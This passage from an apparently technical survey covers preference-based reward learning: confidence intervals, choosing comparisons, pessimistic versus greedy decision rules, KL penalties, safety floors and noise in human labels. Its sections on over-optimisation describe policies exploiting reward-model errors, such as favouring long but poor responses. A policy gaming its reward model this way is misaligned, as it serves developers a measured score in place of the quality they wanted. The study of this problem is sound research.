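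To find a good response, the learner only needs to establish that no rival can be much better. If every half-width is at most $w$, picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at most $w$, so the learner can stop when $w$ reaches an acceptable loss. It can often stop sooner by checking only how much better each rival could be than the current favourite. In the running example, the favourite is B, and the approximate intervals allow C to be at most 1.09 better and A at most 0.16 better.

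These rules check the intervals after every batch, so the intervals must hold at all times. With the approximate intervals, a learner would already have stopped asking about B.

### Batches and computing time

Waiting for each answer before choosing the next question is rarely practical. The practical algorithm of Das and colleagues computes all the widths once and sends the widest comparisons as a batch, without updating the matrix between selections. Such a batch can contain many nearly identical comparisons. In their example with 10,000 prompts, every comparison starts with the same width. If ties are broken at random, a first batch of 100 has only a 1% chance of including the rare prompt.

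This is easy to fix. Without the slopes, the matrix depends on which comparisons the learner asks and not on the answers, so a program can update it after each pick, before anyone has answered. In the same example, the rare prompt then becomes the second question if it wasn't already the first. Zhao and Jun's rounds can also serve as batches, since each round's questions are fixed before its answers arrive. If the smallest gap is 0.1, their analysis requires at most six rounds, while a fixed design requires only one.

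The search can also take a lot of computation. With 60,000 prompts and 30 candidate responses to each, there are 435 pairs per prompt and about 26 million in total. Computing one width directly from 4,096 features takes about 17 million multiplications, so searching every pair takes over $4\times10^{14}$ to choose a single question. Much of this work is repeated. Multiplying each response's features once by a square root of the inverse matrix turns every width into an ordinary distance between two points. Each pair then needs only about 4,096 multiplications, and updating all the widths after a pick takes about the same number per pair.

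Mukherjee and colleagues find that computing time for fixed designs grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidate questions. Calculating information gain requires predictions from a sample of reward functions, which take little computation if the functions share most of a network and a lot if each is a separate language model. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' rule is the hardest to run with general reward functions because it requires a separate search of the confidence set for every pair.

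## Acting while the reward is uncertain

A system usually has to respond to users long before labellers' answers have shown which response is best. In the running example, B's estimated gap over the reference response is 2.20, with an approximate interval from 0.13 to 4.26, and C's is 1.10, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.81. Whether the system chooses B or C depends on how it uses the confidence set.

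### Four decision rules

Let $L(y)$ and $U(y)$ be the lowest and highest rewards, relative to the reference response, that any function in the set gives to response $y$. Let $y^*$ be the best response and $\hat y$ the chosen one.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Largest possible loss if the set contains the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | B | half the width at $y^*$ plus half the width at $\hat y$ |
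| Highest lower bound (pessimism) | C | the width at $y^*$ |
| Highest upper bound (optimism) | B | the width at $\hat y$ |
| Abstain unless the possible loss is small | asks for more answers | the tolerance, plus the cost of asking |

The bound for pessimism takes one line to prove:

$$r(y^*)-r(\hat y)\;\le\; r(y^*)-L(\hat y)\;\le\; r(y^*)-L(y^*)\;\le\; U(y^*)-L(y^*).$$

The first step holds because the true reward of the chosen response is at least its lower bound. The second holds because no response has a higher lower bound than $\hat y$, and the third holds because the true reward of the best response is at most its upper bound. Poorly measured responses don't affect the bound unless one of them is the best. In the example, if B is truly best, picking C can lose up to $4.26-0.38=3.88$, slightly less than the width of B's interval.

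Optimism has a similar proof, but the loss depends on the width of the confidence interval at the chosen response. This is useful when labellers will make more comparisons, because comparing the chosen response with others narrows that interval. If the response is poor, the comparisons soon show it. With a fixed dataset, optimism tends to pick whatever labellers have tested least, and there are no new comparisons to show whether that was a mistake.

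An abstaining system that tolerates a loss of at most 0.5 would ask more questions, because C could still be 1.09 better than B. In the meantime, it could show the reference response or refer the user to a person. The tolerance should be higher when questions are more expensive.

A cautious person could still choose B to minimise the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly, because B can be at most 1.09 worse than C, while C can be 3.28 worse than B. B also does better on average if every win probability was equally likely at the start. Given the answers, its average gap over the reference is then 1.83, compared with 1.07 for C. C's advantage is that its reward is more certain, which matters most when a bad response does more harm than an excellent one does good.

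### Overrated responses

The case for pessimism is stronger when there are many candidates. Suppose a thousand responses have a true reward of 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Another response has a true reward of 2, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the thousand estimates will be about 3.2, so the best-estimate rule almost certainly picks one of the responses with no reward. If each lower bound is four standard deviations below the estimate, the highest of the thousand lower bounds is about $-0.8$. The good response has a lower bound of about 1.6, so the pessimistic rule picks it. An accurate prior would have a similar effect, because it pulls poorly measured estimates towards the typical reward.

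Pessimism fails here if the bounds are too narrow. If each lower bound is half a standard deviation below the estimated reward, as *RewardUQ* did for the Laplace approximation, the highest of the thousand lower bounds is about 2.7 and the system again picks a worthless response. If the true reward of the chosen response is $e$ below its lower bound, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises by $e$. Choosing the highest of many lower bounds also makes such an error more likely, because it favours responses whose lower bounds are too high.

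A confidence set can miss the true reward and still lead to good decisions. For example, labellers who sometimes answer at random make the fitted gaps too small. But when each response has its own parameter, as in the running example, the order of the gaps stays the same, so with enough data the system still picks the best response. Errors that change the order, such as a shared preference for long responses, are more dangerous.

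### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The best-known guarantee for pessimism with preference data comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their rewards are linear, and the comparisons are already in hand. Each policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that picks a response to every prompt, gets the lowest average reward that the confidence ellipsoid allows:

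$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_x\big[\theta^\top(\phi(x,\pi(x))-v)\big].$$

The system uses the policy with the highest $\hat J$. The vector $v$ holds the features of some baseline from which to measure rewards. Leaving out regularisation, the loss averaged over prompts is at most

$$C\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\Big\|,$$

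where $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the $n$ comparisons. The last factor is small if the comparisons carry information about the best policy. The data needn't say anything about bad policies.

The bound is again loose because $\kappa$ is large. If rewards lie between $-3$ and 3, $\kappa$ is about 405. The theorem as printed uses the largest reward, which would give 22, but the proof correctly uses the largest gap between rewards. With ten features, $\delta=0.05$ and a last factor of 1, bringing the bound below one unit of reward takes about 2.1 million comparisons, before counting the unknown constant $C$.

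Zhu and colleagues also construct a case where the best-estimate rule fails. There are four responses, with weights of $-1$ and 0.1 on two features:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the last is between 2 and 3. Response 2 wins that comparison with probability 27%. The estimate of the first weight is then positive, so the system picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27, however many comparisons of responses 1 and 2 the dataset contains. (The theorem gives 0.1, because the proof also multiplies by the probability of an event that it doesn't need.)

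A pessimistic system with response 3 as its baseline avoids this. Whenever the set contains the true weights, the lower bounds for responses 1 and 2 are at most $-0.9$ and $-1$, while response 3 has a value of 0. The system therefore picks response 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1.

The best estimate fails here because the dataset contains only one answer that determines the first weight. With 30 comparisons of responses 2 and 3, the chance that response 2 wins most of them is below 1%. Pessimism has the advantage on problems where the data cover the best option well, but not in the worst case over all problems. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues that, for bandits with a fixed dataset, the best-estimate rule's worst case is as good as that of any rule that adjusts for confidence, up to constants.

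The baseline $v$ can change a pessimistic system's choice. With the reference response as the baseline, C has the highest lower bound in the running example, so the system picks C. With B as the baseline, B has a value of exactly 0 and every other response has a negative lower bound, so the system picks B. With A as the baseline, it picks A, because C's lead over A could be as low as $-0.05$ and B's as low as $-0.16$. A pessimistic system moves away from its baseline only when the data show that another response is better. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline. The reference response is a natural choice in the example because labellers have compared every other response with it.

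### When the best estimate is enough

Developers rarely train a language model to maximise reward alone. They usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is the model before preference training, and so maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones. A small $\eta$ makes the penalty strong. The solution multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{\eta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

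With such a penalty, the system spreads its choices over several responses, so an overrated one does less damage. Suppose the reference policy picks each of A, B, C and the reference response 25% of the time, and $\eta=1$. The table gives the average reward when B's true gap is 2.20 and when it is 0.13, assuming the other estimates are correct.

| Rule | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward if B's gap is 2.20 | Average reward if B's gap is 0.13 |
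|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 100% | 0% | 2.20 | 0.13 |
| Highest lower bound | 0% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| KL penalty with estimates | 63% | 21% | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| KL penalty with lower bounds | 27% | 34% | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, under a KL penalty, acting on the best estimate of the reward is enough, both with a fixed dataset and when collecting answers during learning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a factor of $e^\eta$ of the reference policy's, so data that cover the reference policy also cover every candidate. Small reward errors also cause little loss. The loss, including the penalty, is approximately $\eta/2$ times the variance of the reward errors, so with $\eta=1$, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 cause a loss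 of about 0.005. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, halving the loss takes about twice as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many it would take if the loss were proportional to the error.

The drawback is how fast the guarantee weakens as the penalty does. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$n\ \ge\ 6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C_0\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

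where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $C_0$ measures how well the data cover the reference policy (1 is ideal). With 1,000 candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 119,000 comparisons for $\eta=1$ and 1.8 billion for $\eta=5$. At $\eta=1$, training can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most 2.7. The theorem is thus most useful when the policy barely changes.

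When the system keeps receiving answers, the KL penalty also provides the exploration that would otherwise come from optimism. An underrated response keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\eta}$ of its reference probability, so the system continues to show it and can correct the mistake. Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, again with a factor of $e^\eta$. In their simulations, with six possible responses and $\eta=1$, the best-estimate rule had slightly higher regret than optimistic rules. Their algorithm compares each response from the new policy with one from the reference policy, but the regret counts only the new policy's response. If users see both, the loss from the reference responses grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

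Later work has clarified when pessimism is still useful. Wu and colleagues describe their fixed-dataset result as needing data that cover a single policy, which is the reference policy rather than the optimal one. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), covering the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient for learning under a KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that a pessimistic method achieves the same $1/\varepsilon$ rate under this weaker condition, with a polynomial rather than exponential dependence on $\eta$. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* gives an example, with a single decision and observed rewards, where using the best estimate fails even though the data cover the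 optimal policy. A matching example for comparisons would settle a conjecture from 2024. For two-player games with a KL penalty, however, *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains sharp guarantees without lower confidence bounds if the data meet a stronger coverage condition suited to games.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, judges the fitted reward only by whether it ranks the right response first. By this criterion, the expected loss from using the top-ranked response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that the best response leads by some fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers possible.

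This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a small enough change to a reward function can't alter which response is best when that response leads by a fixed margin. If small changes within the class can turn any function into any other, as with linear rewards whose weights have bounded length, then all the functions must share the same best response, and no preference data is needed to find it. The result is therefore informative only for classes made up of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate reward functions. For a finite list, it explains well why simple methods can find the best response quickly.

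### Safety floors

A company might want a guarantee that a learning system never does much worse than the one it replaces. With numerical rewards, a conservative bandit algorithm tries something new only if a lower bound on the algorithm's total reward stays above, say, 95% of the old system's total. Comparisons alone aren't enough for this test, because they reveal only differences in reward. Even with unlimited comparisons, we couldn't establish that C's reward is above 5 or that it is at least 95% of another option's reward.

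*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) proves that copying the test from numerical rewards can fail badly. In its example, each response's reward is 0.5 plus a small multiple of a feature that varies between responses. The 0.5 is the weight on a feature that all responses share, so it cancels in every comparison. The confidence set therefore always contains a function that sets this weight to 0 and puts all rewards below 0.24. The old system always picks the worse of two available responses, so every choice the learner could make is safe. Yet with a 95% requirement, the test makes the learner use the old system in at least 47.5% of rounds, however long it runs.

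The learner in this example knows the old system's exact rewards, but the copied test uses them only to set the target and to credit rounds in which the old system responds. Deb and colleagues point out that a better test would avoid the problem. It would express each new response's reward as the old response's reward plus a gap, which cancels the unknown offset. An absolute floor is then possible if another source, such as measured sales or accident rates, supplies the old system's reward on the same scale.

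Without such a source, one can still set a relative floor. Deb and colleagues score each response by its probability of beating the best one available, which is at most 50% and depends only on gaps. They require the running total of the better score in each displayed pair to stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the old system's total. Their algorithm for linear rewards keeps a budget. Suppose the old system's response scores 0.4 and $\alpha=0.05$:

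- A pair that includes the old response adds $0.05\times0.4=0.02$ to the budget.
- If the confidence set limits the loss of an exploratory pair to $c$, its better score is at least $0.5-c/4$, so the pair changes the budget by $0.5-c/4-0.38$.
- The algorithm shows the exploratory pair only if the budget stays at or above zero. Otherwise it shows the old response with whichever promising partner is most informative.

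Comparing the old response with itself would be equally safe but would teach the learner nothing. Early on, the confidence set may allow a loss of 3, and it then takes 32 safe rounds to accumulate the 0.63 of safety margin that one exploratory pair uses. Once $c$ falls to 0.48, exploration uses none of this margin.

In simulations with ten features and 50 responses to choose from, the version without a floor fell to 83.9% of the old system's total and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99.1%, but its regret over 10,000 rounds was 39% higher than that of the version without a floor. Always using the old system had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative version. These runs used intervals a twentieth as wide as the proof requires, so the proof doesn't explain why the conservative version stayed above 95%.

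The floor also counts only the better response in each pair, so a dangerous response passes the test if it is displayed next to the old one. Counting only the better response makes sense when users ignore the worse option, as they might with film recommendations, but it wouldn't protect someone who follows bad medical advice. Because the test uses running totals, a surplus from early rounds can also offset poor responses later. Deb and colleagues leave for future work a floor that every displayed pair must meet.

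### How far to optimise

Reward hacking is also called reward over-optimisation because it gets worse the harder a language model is optimised. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and later fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve the average reward by more than

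$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term limits how far a policy can shift towards good responses. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and nothing is known about the rest. Even if the rewards of those $2pM$ responses were known exactly, a policy could do no better than the best of them, and the maximum of many normal variables grows very slowly with their number.

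If one response in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, the improvement is at most 2.9 standard deviations with 30,000 comparisons and 3.6 with 300,000, so ten times the data raises the limit by about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is about 5.7, roughly the divergence from picking the best of 800 sampled responses. Optimising beyond that mostly exploits errors in the reward model.

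To test the formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its choices. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 pairs. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the amount of data. It held for both best-of-$N$ sampling and direct reweighting of the policy, and when they added noise to the labels. But none of the labels came from people, and the theory doesn't cover active learning because it assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier answers.

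### Penalising uncertain rewards

A KL penalty discourages all departures from the reference policy, including those towards responses that labellers have judged many times. An uncertainty penalty aims at the responses whose rewards are poorly known. It replaces the reward with

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,u(x,y),$$

where $u$ is usually the spread of an ensemble's predictions. *RewardUQ* lists several relatives of this method. Some developers discard uncertain samples, others train the policy against the worst plausible reward, and others pick the best of several samples by lower bound. Taking the lowest prediction from an ensemble of five is like subtracting about 1.2 standard deviations, if the predictions are normally distributed.

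Aouad et al. cite early experiments by Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. as evidence that ensembles and pessimistic adjustments can reduce over-optimisation. However, an ensemble penalty can do less than the theory of pessimism predicts.

Ensemble members can differ by an additive constant, which increases the spread of every response's reward. Suppose this constant has a standard deviation of 3.5, as in the earlier example with two heads, and two responses have further, independent uncertainties of 1 and 0.1. Their spreads are then $\sqrt{3.5^2+1^2}\approx3.64$ and $\sqrt{3.5^2+0.1^2}\approx3.50$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the spread, the two penalties should differ by $0.9\beta$ but differ by only $0.14\beta$, so the method barely distinguishes the responses. Subtracting each member's reward for a common baseline response before measuring the spread removes the constant.

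The other is that ensemble members make the same mistakes. Write member $k$'s prediction as

$$r_k(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(x,y)+e_k(x,y),$$

where $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_k$ is member $k$'s own. The spread depends only on the $e_k$. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the spread is about 32% of the typical error, and an interval of two spreads on either side of the average contains the true reward about 49% of the time instead of 95%. Adding more members hardly helps, because averaging reduces only the individual errors.

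Suppose the better response in the training data was nearly always the longer one. A reward function that rewards quality would fit this data, and so would one that rewards length. A confidence set built from a rich enough class contains both, so it gives a wide interval for a long, poor response. An ensemble may contain only functions that reward length, because its members are trained on the same data from the same pretrained model, and length is easier to detect than quality. Suppose the members give a long, worthless response with a true reward of 0 an average reward of 2, with a spread of 0.1. After a penalty of two spreads, its reward is 1.8. A good short response with a true reward of 1, which the members estimate correctly on average but with a spread of 0.3, gets only 0.4. The penalty only counters errors on which the members disagree, so hard optimisation ends up exploiting the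 errors they share.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses another form of pessimism, in robotics. It first chooses comparisons between recorded movements on which an ensemble's predictions of long-term reward disagree most. It then trains a policy on the learned reward, giving less weight to future rewards where these predictions vary most. The method did better than earlier ones on simulated locomotion, manipulation and navigation tasks, and needed only ten comparisons for some of the manipulation tasks.

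Giving less weight to the future is pessimistic only if future rewards are positive. With a reward of $-1$ at every step, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the long-term total from $-100$ to $-10$, which makes the uncertain option look better. Yang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but comparisons of equally long movements can't confirm this, because a constant added to every reward cancels out. The rule also applies to a fixed percentage of each training batch, so it penalises some predictions even when all of them are accurate.

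None of these penalties can correct an error that the whole ensemble shares, but new comparisons can. In the length example, suppose one function scores a short, good response 2 higher than a long, poor one, and the other scores it 2 lower. If labellers judge by quality, roughly seven answers to that comparison would exclude the function that rewards length from an elementary confidence set of radius 9.9. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement would never select this pair if all the members agreed on it, so such responses have to be found another way, for example by having people compare samples from the newly trained policy.

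## How people's answers depart from the assumed noise

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. This requires labellers to share one reward function, to be equally erratic on every comparison, and to answer independently, regardless of how the learner picks its questions. People violate most of these conditions to some degree. How much this matters depends on whether another reward function in the confidence set can make up for the error.

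### A wrong scale and a wrong curve

A wrong temperature only changes the scale of the rewards. If labellers are twice as consistent as the learner assumes, a function with doubled rewards predicts the correct probabilities for all their answers. The guarantees hold for this function if the reward bound $S$ is large enough to include it, so a larger $S$ can allow for an unknown scale.

Inattention, by contrast, makes the confidence set shrink around the wrong function, as the earlier example of labellers who sometimes choose at random showed, and coverage can fall quickly. Suppose attentive labellers prefer one response 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94, but 10% of answers are coin flips. The fitted gap then tends to 2.25. The usual 95% interval contains the true gap about two-thirds of the time after 40 answers, half of the time after 100, and almost never after 1,000,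 when the interval is about [2.04, 2.47].

If labellers only ever answered this one comparison, a smaller scale would explain the result perfectly. But coin flips shrink large gaps more than small ones:

| True gap | Win share without coin flips | Win share with 10% coin flips | Fitted gap | Fitted gap ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2.94 | 95.0% | 90.5% | 2.25 | 0.77 |
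| 5.89 | 99.7% | 94.8% | 2.89 | 0.49 |

No single temperature or reward function produces all three rows. Suppose A beats B by 2.94 and B beats C by 2.94, so A beats C by 5.89. The answers about neighbouring responses imply that A leads C by $2.25+2.25\approx4.51$, while direct comparisons of A and C imply 2.89. Raising $S$ doesn't help, because under every reward function the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. A larger radius only makes the set exclude the true function later.

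How often people answer as if by coin flip depends on who they are and what they are judging. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough lower estimate. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, online participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session. In the larger of two studies, with 82 people, participants gave their own usual answer to the three easy comparisons 99.0% to 99.6% of the time. A coin flip matches the usual answer half of the time, so about 1% to 2% of these answers may have been coin flips. If 2% of answers were coin flips, the fitted gap in the example would be 2.77, and a typical interval would exclude the true value after around 2,300 answers.

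These participants had excellent approval ratings, the researchers dropped sessions with failed attention checks, and a typical easy question took five or six seconds to answer. Comparing two long responses is more tedious. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which paid crowd workers to compare language model responses, discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Not all of those judgements were random, but a 10% rate of random answers isn't unreasonable for unfiltered data.

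Some researchers simulate cruder mistakes by flipping labels. Christiano and colleagues flipped 10% of their simulated labels, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). A flipped label is always the opposite of what the labeller meant, whereas a label chosen by coin flip is right half the time. With 10% of labels flipped, the better response in the example would win only 86% of the time, and the fitted gap would be 1.82.

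### Whether people repeat their own answers

People contradict themselves much more often on hard questions. Boerstler and colleagues also repeated three comparisons on which participants disagreed with one another, and people gave their own usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time.

There is less evidence of this kind about language model responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one that drew on stored information about them and one that didn't. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better.

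If both answers are independent draws from the same probabilities, someone who agrees with themselves 68% of the time picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. This estimate is probably too low for forced choices, because "about the same" was also an option and counted as a change. The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones (the difference is 1.4 standard errors), though it would be surprising if they weren't. Because the weak preferences were so inconsistent, the study tested its reward model only on the strong ones. Its reported accuracy of 72.8% is therefore for the easier comparisons.

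Numerical ratings can vary much more. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same person in the PRISM dataset gave to nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases.

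These figures are hard to convert into error rates for comparisons, because some changes in ratings don't affect comparisons. If someone rates every response more generously on Tuesday than on Monday, the shift cancels when they compare two responses side by side.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that a better noise model would not be enough, because some people have no real preference to measure and because inconsistent raters' answers lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect. A rater who scores everything above 90 cannot give two ratings 15 points apart, so raters who see harm everywhere will look consistent. Their first point is stronger. People without a preference answer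 at random, and if such answers are more common for some topics than others, the distortion will vary in size between prompts.

### Disagreement between people

Agreement between labellers depends heavily on what they are judging. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared 300 pairs of responses and could declare ties agreed almost 80% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 81% agreement for ordinary human annotation of objective qualities and 76% for subjective ones. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that two people judging the persuasiveness of arguments agreed 56% of the time.

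Other studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge the same 120 pairs of answers. Alpha was 0.47 after leaving out one person who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the cases where two people differed, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a much lower average alpha of 0.07 for comparisons of stories. People typically spent between two and seven minutes on a pair, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to carelessness. One person favoured stories from reasoning models 70% to 80% of the time on most criteria, while another preferred the non-reasoning versions.

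Low agreement between people can be consistent with the Bradley-Terry model. If everyone shares a reward function and the reward gap between two responses is 0.72, each person picks the better response 67% of the time and two people agree 56% of the time. The same 56% could come from people with firm but opposite preferences. Distinguishing these cases requires asking the same person the same question more than once.

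On one comparison in the kidney study, 53% of answers favoured the first patient and 47% the second. If every participant had had a 53% chance of choosing the first patient each time, each person's more frequent answer would have made up about 60% of their answers over 10 to 20 repetitions. It made up 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly stable views. Moral choices between patients may divide people more than most language model responses do, but the assumption of one shared reward clearly fails on this kind of question.

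When people's preferences differ, it is unclear what the confidence set should contain. Suppose 60% of people prefer response B to response A by a gap of 3, and the other 40% prefer A by a gap of 6. On average, A's reward is 0.6 higher. But A wins only 43% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is $-0.29$ and the reward model ranks B first. The logistic function flattens out at large gaps, so the minority's gap of 6 affects the fit little more than a gap of 3 would. Whether the model's ranking is wrong depends on whether the developer wanted the highest average reward or the majority's choice.

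If A wins 50% of its comparisons with B, everyone could be indifferent, or half the people could always choose A and half always choose B. Collecting more answers of the same kind can't always distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers from annotators with different preferences cannot identify the mix of those preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

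Average preferences can still be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people about advertisements in language model responses, and the preferences estimated from random halves of the data had a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the average was stable across the labels collected. If the same people contributed to both halves, it is weaker evidence about whether a different group would have the same average.

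### Several answers from the same person

Differences between people also make intervals too narrow, even if the average preference is exactly what the developer wants. Suppose 40 answers come from four people, ten each, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the win share is then larger than for independent answers by a factor of

$$1+(10-1)\times0.1=1.9.$$

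The 40 answers carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. The standard error should be 1.38 times what it would be if all 40 were independent, so a nominal 95% interval that assumes independence covers the population's average preference only about 85% of the time.

In the running example, response C won 30 of 40 comparisons with the reference response, and its approximate interval was [0.38, 1.81]. If the answers had come from four people in this way, the interval should have been [0.11, 2.08]. However many questions these four people answer, their answers can never give more information than $4/0.1=40$ independent ones. After 1,000 answers, the nominal 95% interval would cover the population average only about 30% of the time, because it keeps narrowing around the average of these four people.

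A correlation of 0.1 is modest for contested questions. If all participants in the kidney study were equally stable, the evenly split comparison would have a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, ten answers from each of four people would give about 60% coverage. The correlation could be close to zero for questions where nearly everyone agrees, or for answers to unrelated prompts.

Public data often make it impossible to check whether answers are independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, come without the voter's identity, and one person may cast many. Treating these votes as independent seems too optimistic. In Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, the variance of the main set of Arena votes around the fitted model was 1.71 times what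 independent votes would produce. A nominal 95% interval that ignored this would cover about 87%. The extra variation could come from repeat voters or from an error in the answer model, and the same paper found such an error.

### One temperature for every comparison

An unknown temperature is harmless only if it is the same for every comparison. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes about 129 language models. Arena gives each model a score $s$, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts the votes from the differences. The paper adds a multiplier:

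$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\big(k_{ij}(s_i-s_j)\big),$$

where $k_{ij}$ is 1 for models from different labs and can take other values for related models. After dropping ties, the estimate of $k$ was 1.37 for two versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. In a much smaller set of votes from a year later, the estimates were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

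Psychologists have known of this pattern for decades. When two options are nearly alike, a person compares them on the few details that differ and picks the better one more reliably. This can be modeled by letting each option's appeal vary randomly with standard deviation $s_0$, with correlation $\rho$ between the variations of $i$ and $j$. Shared variation cancels, so the difference in appeal has standard deviation $s_0\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, and similar options are easier to tell apart. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to $\rho = 0.47$ if $\rho = 0$ for unrelated models.

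The Arena evidence doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because Arena scores a language model across many prompts, while a reward model scores a response to a particular prompt. The same pattern could arise on Arena if related models did well and badly on the same prompts. The closest evidence for reward models comes from people's comparisons of summaries, where the multiplier was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24) when the same model wrote both summaries. The effect was not clear in that dataset's training portion alone, and Bakshi and colleagues treat the question as open.

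An effect of this size would do limited damage. Multiplying a reward gap of 1 by 1.17 raises the better response's win probability from 73.1% to 76.3%. Even if another candidate function fitted the higher figure exactly, it would take about 3,700 answers to exclude the true function from an elementary set of radius 9.9. The paper's correction for the effect also hardly changes the order of Arena's leaderboard.

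### Assuming that people are too rational

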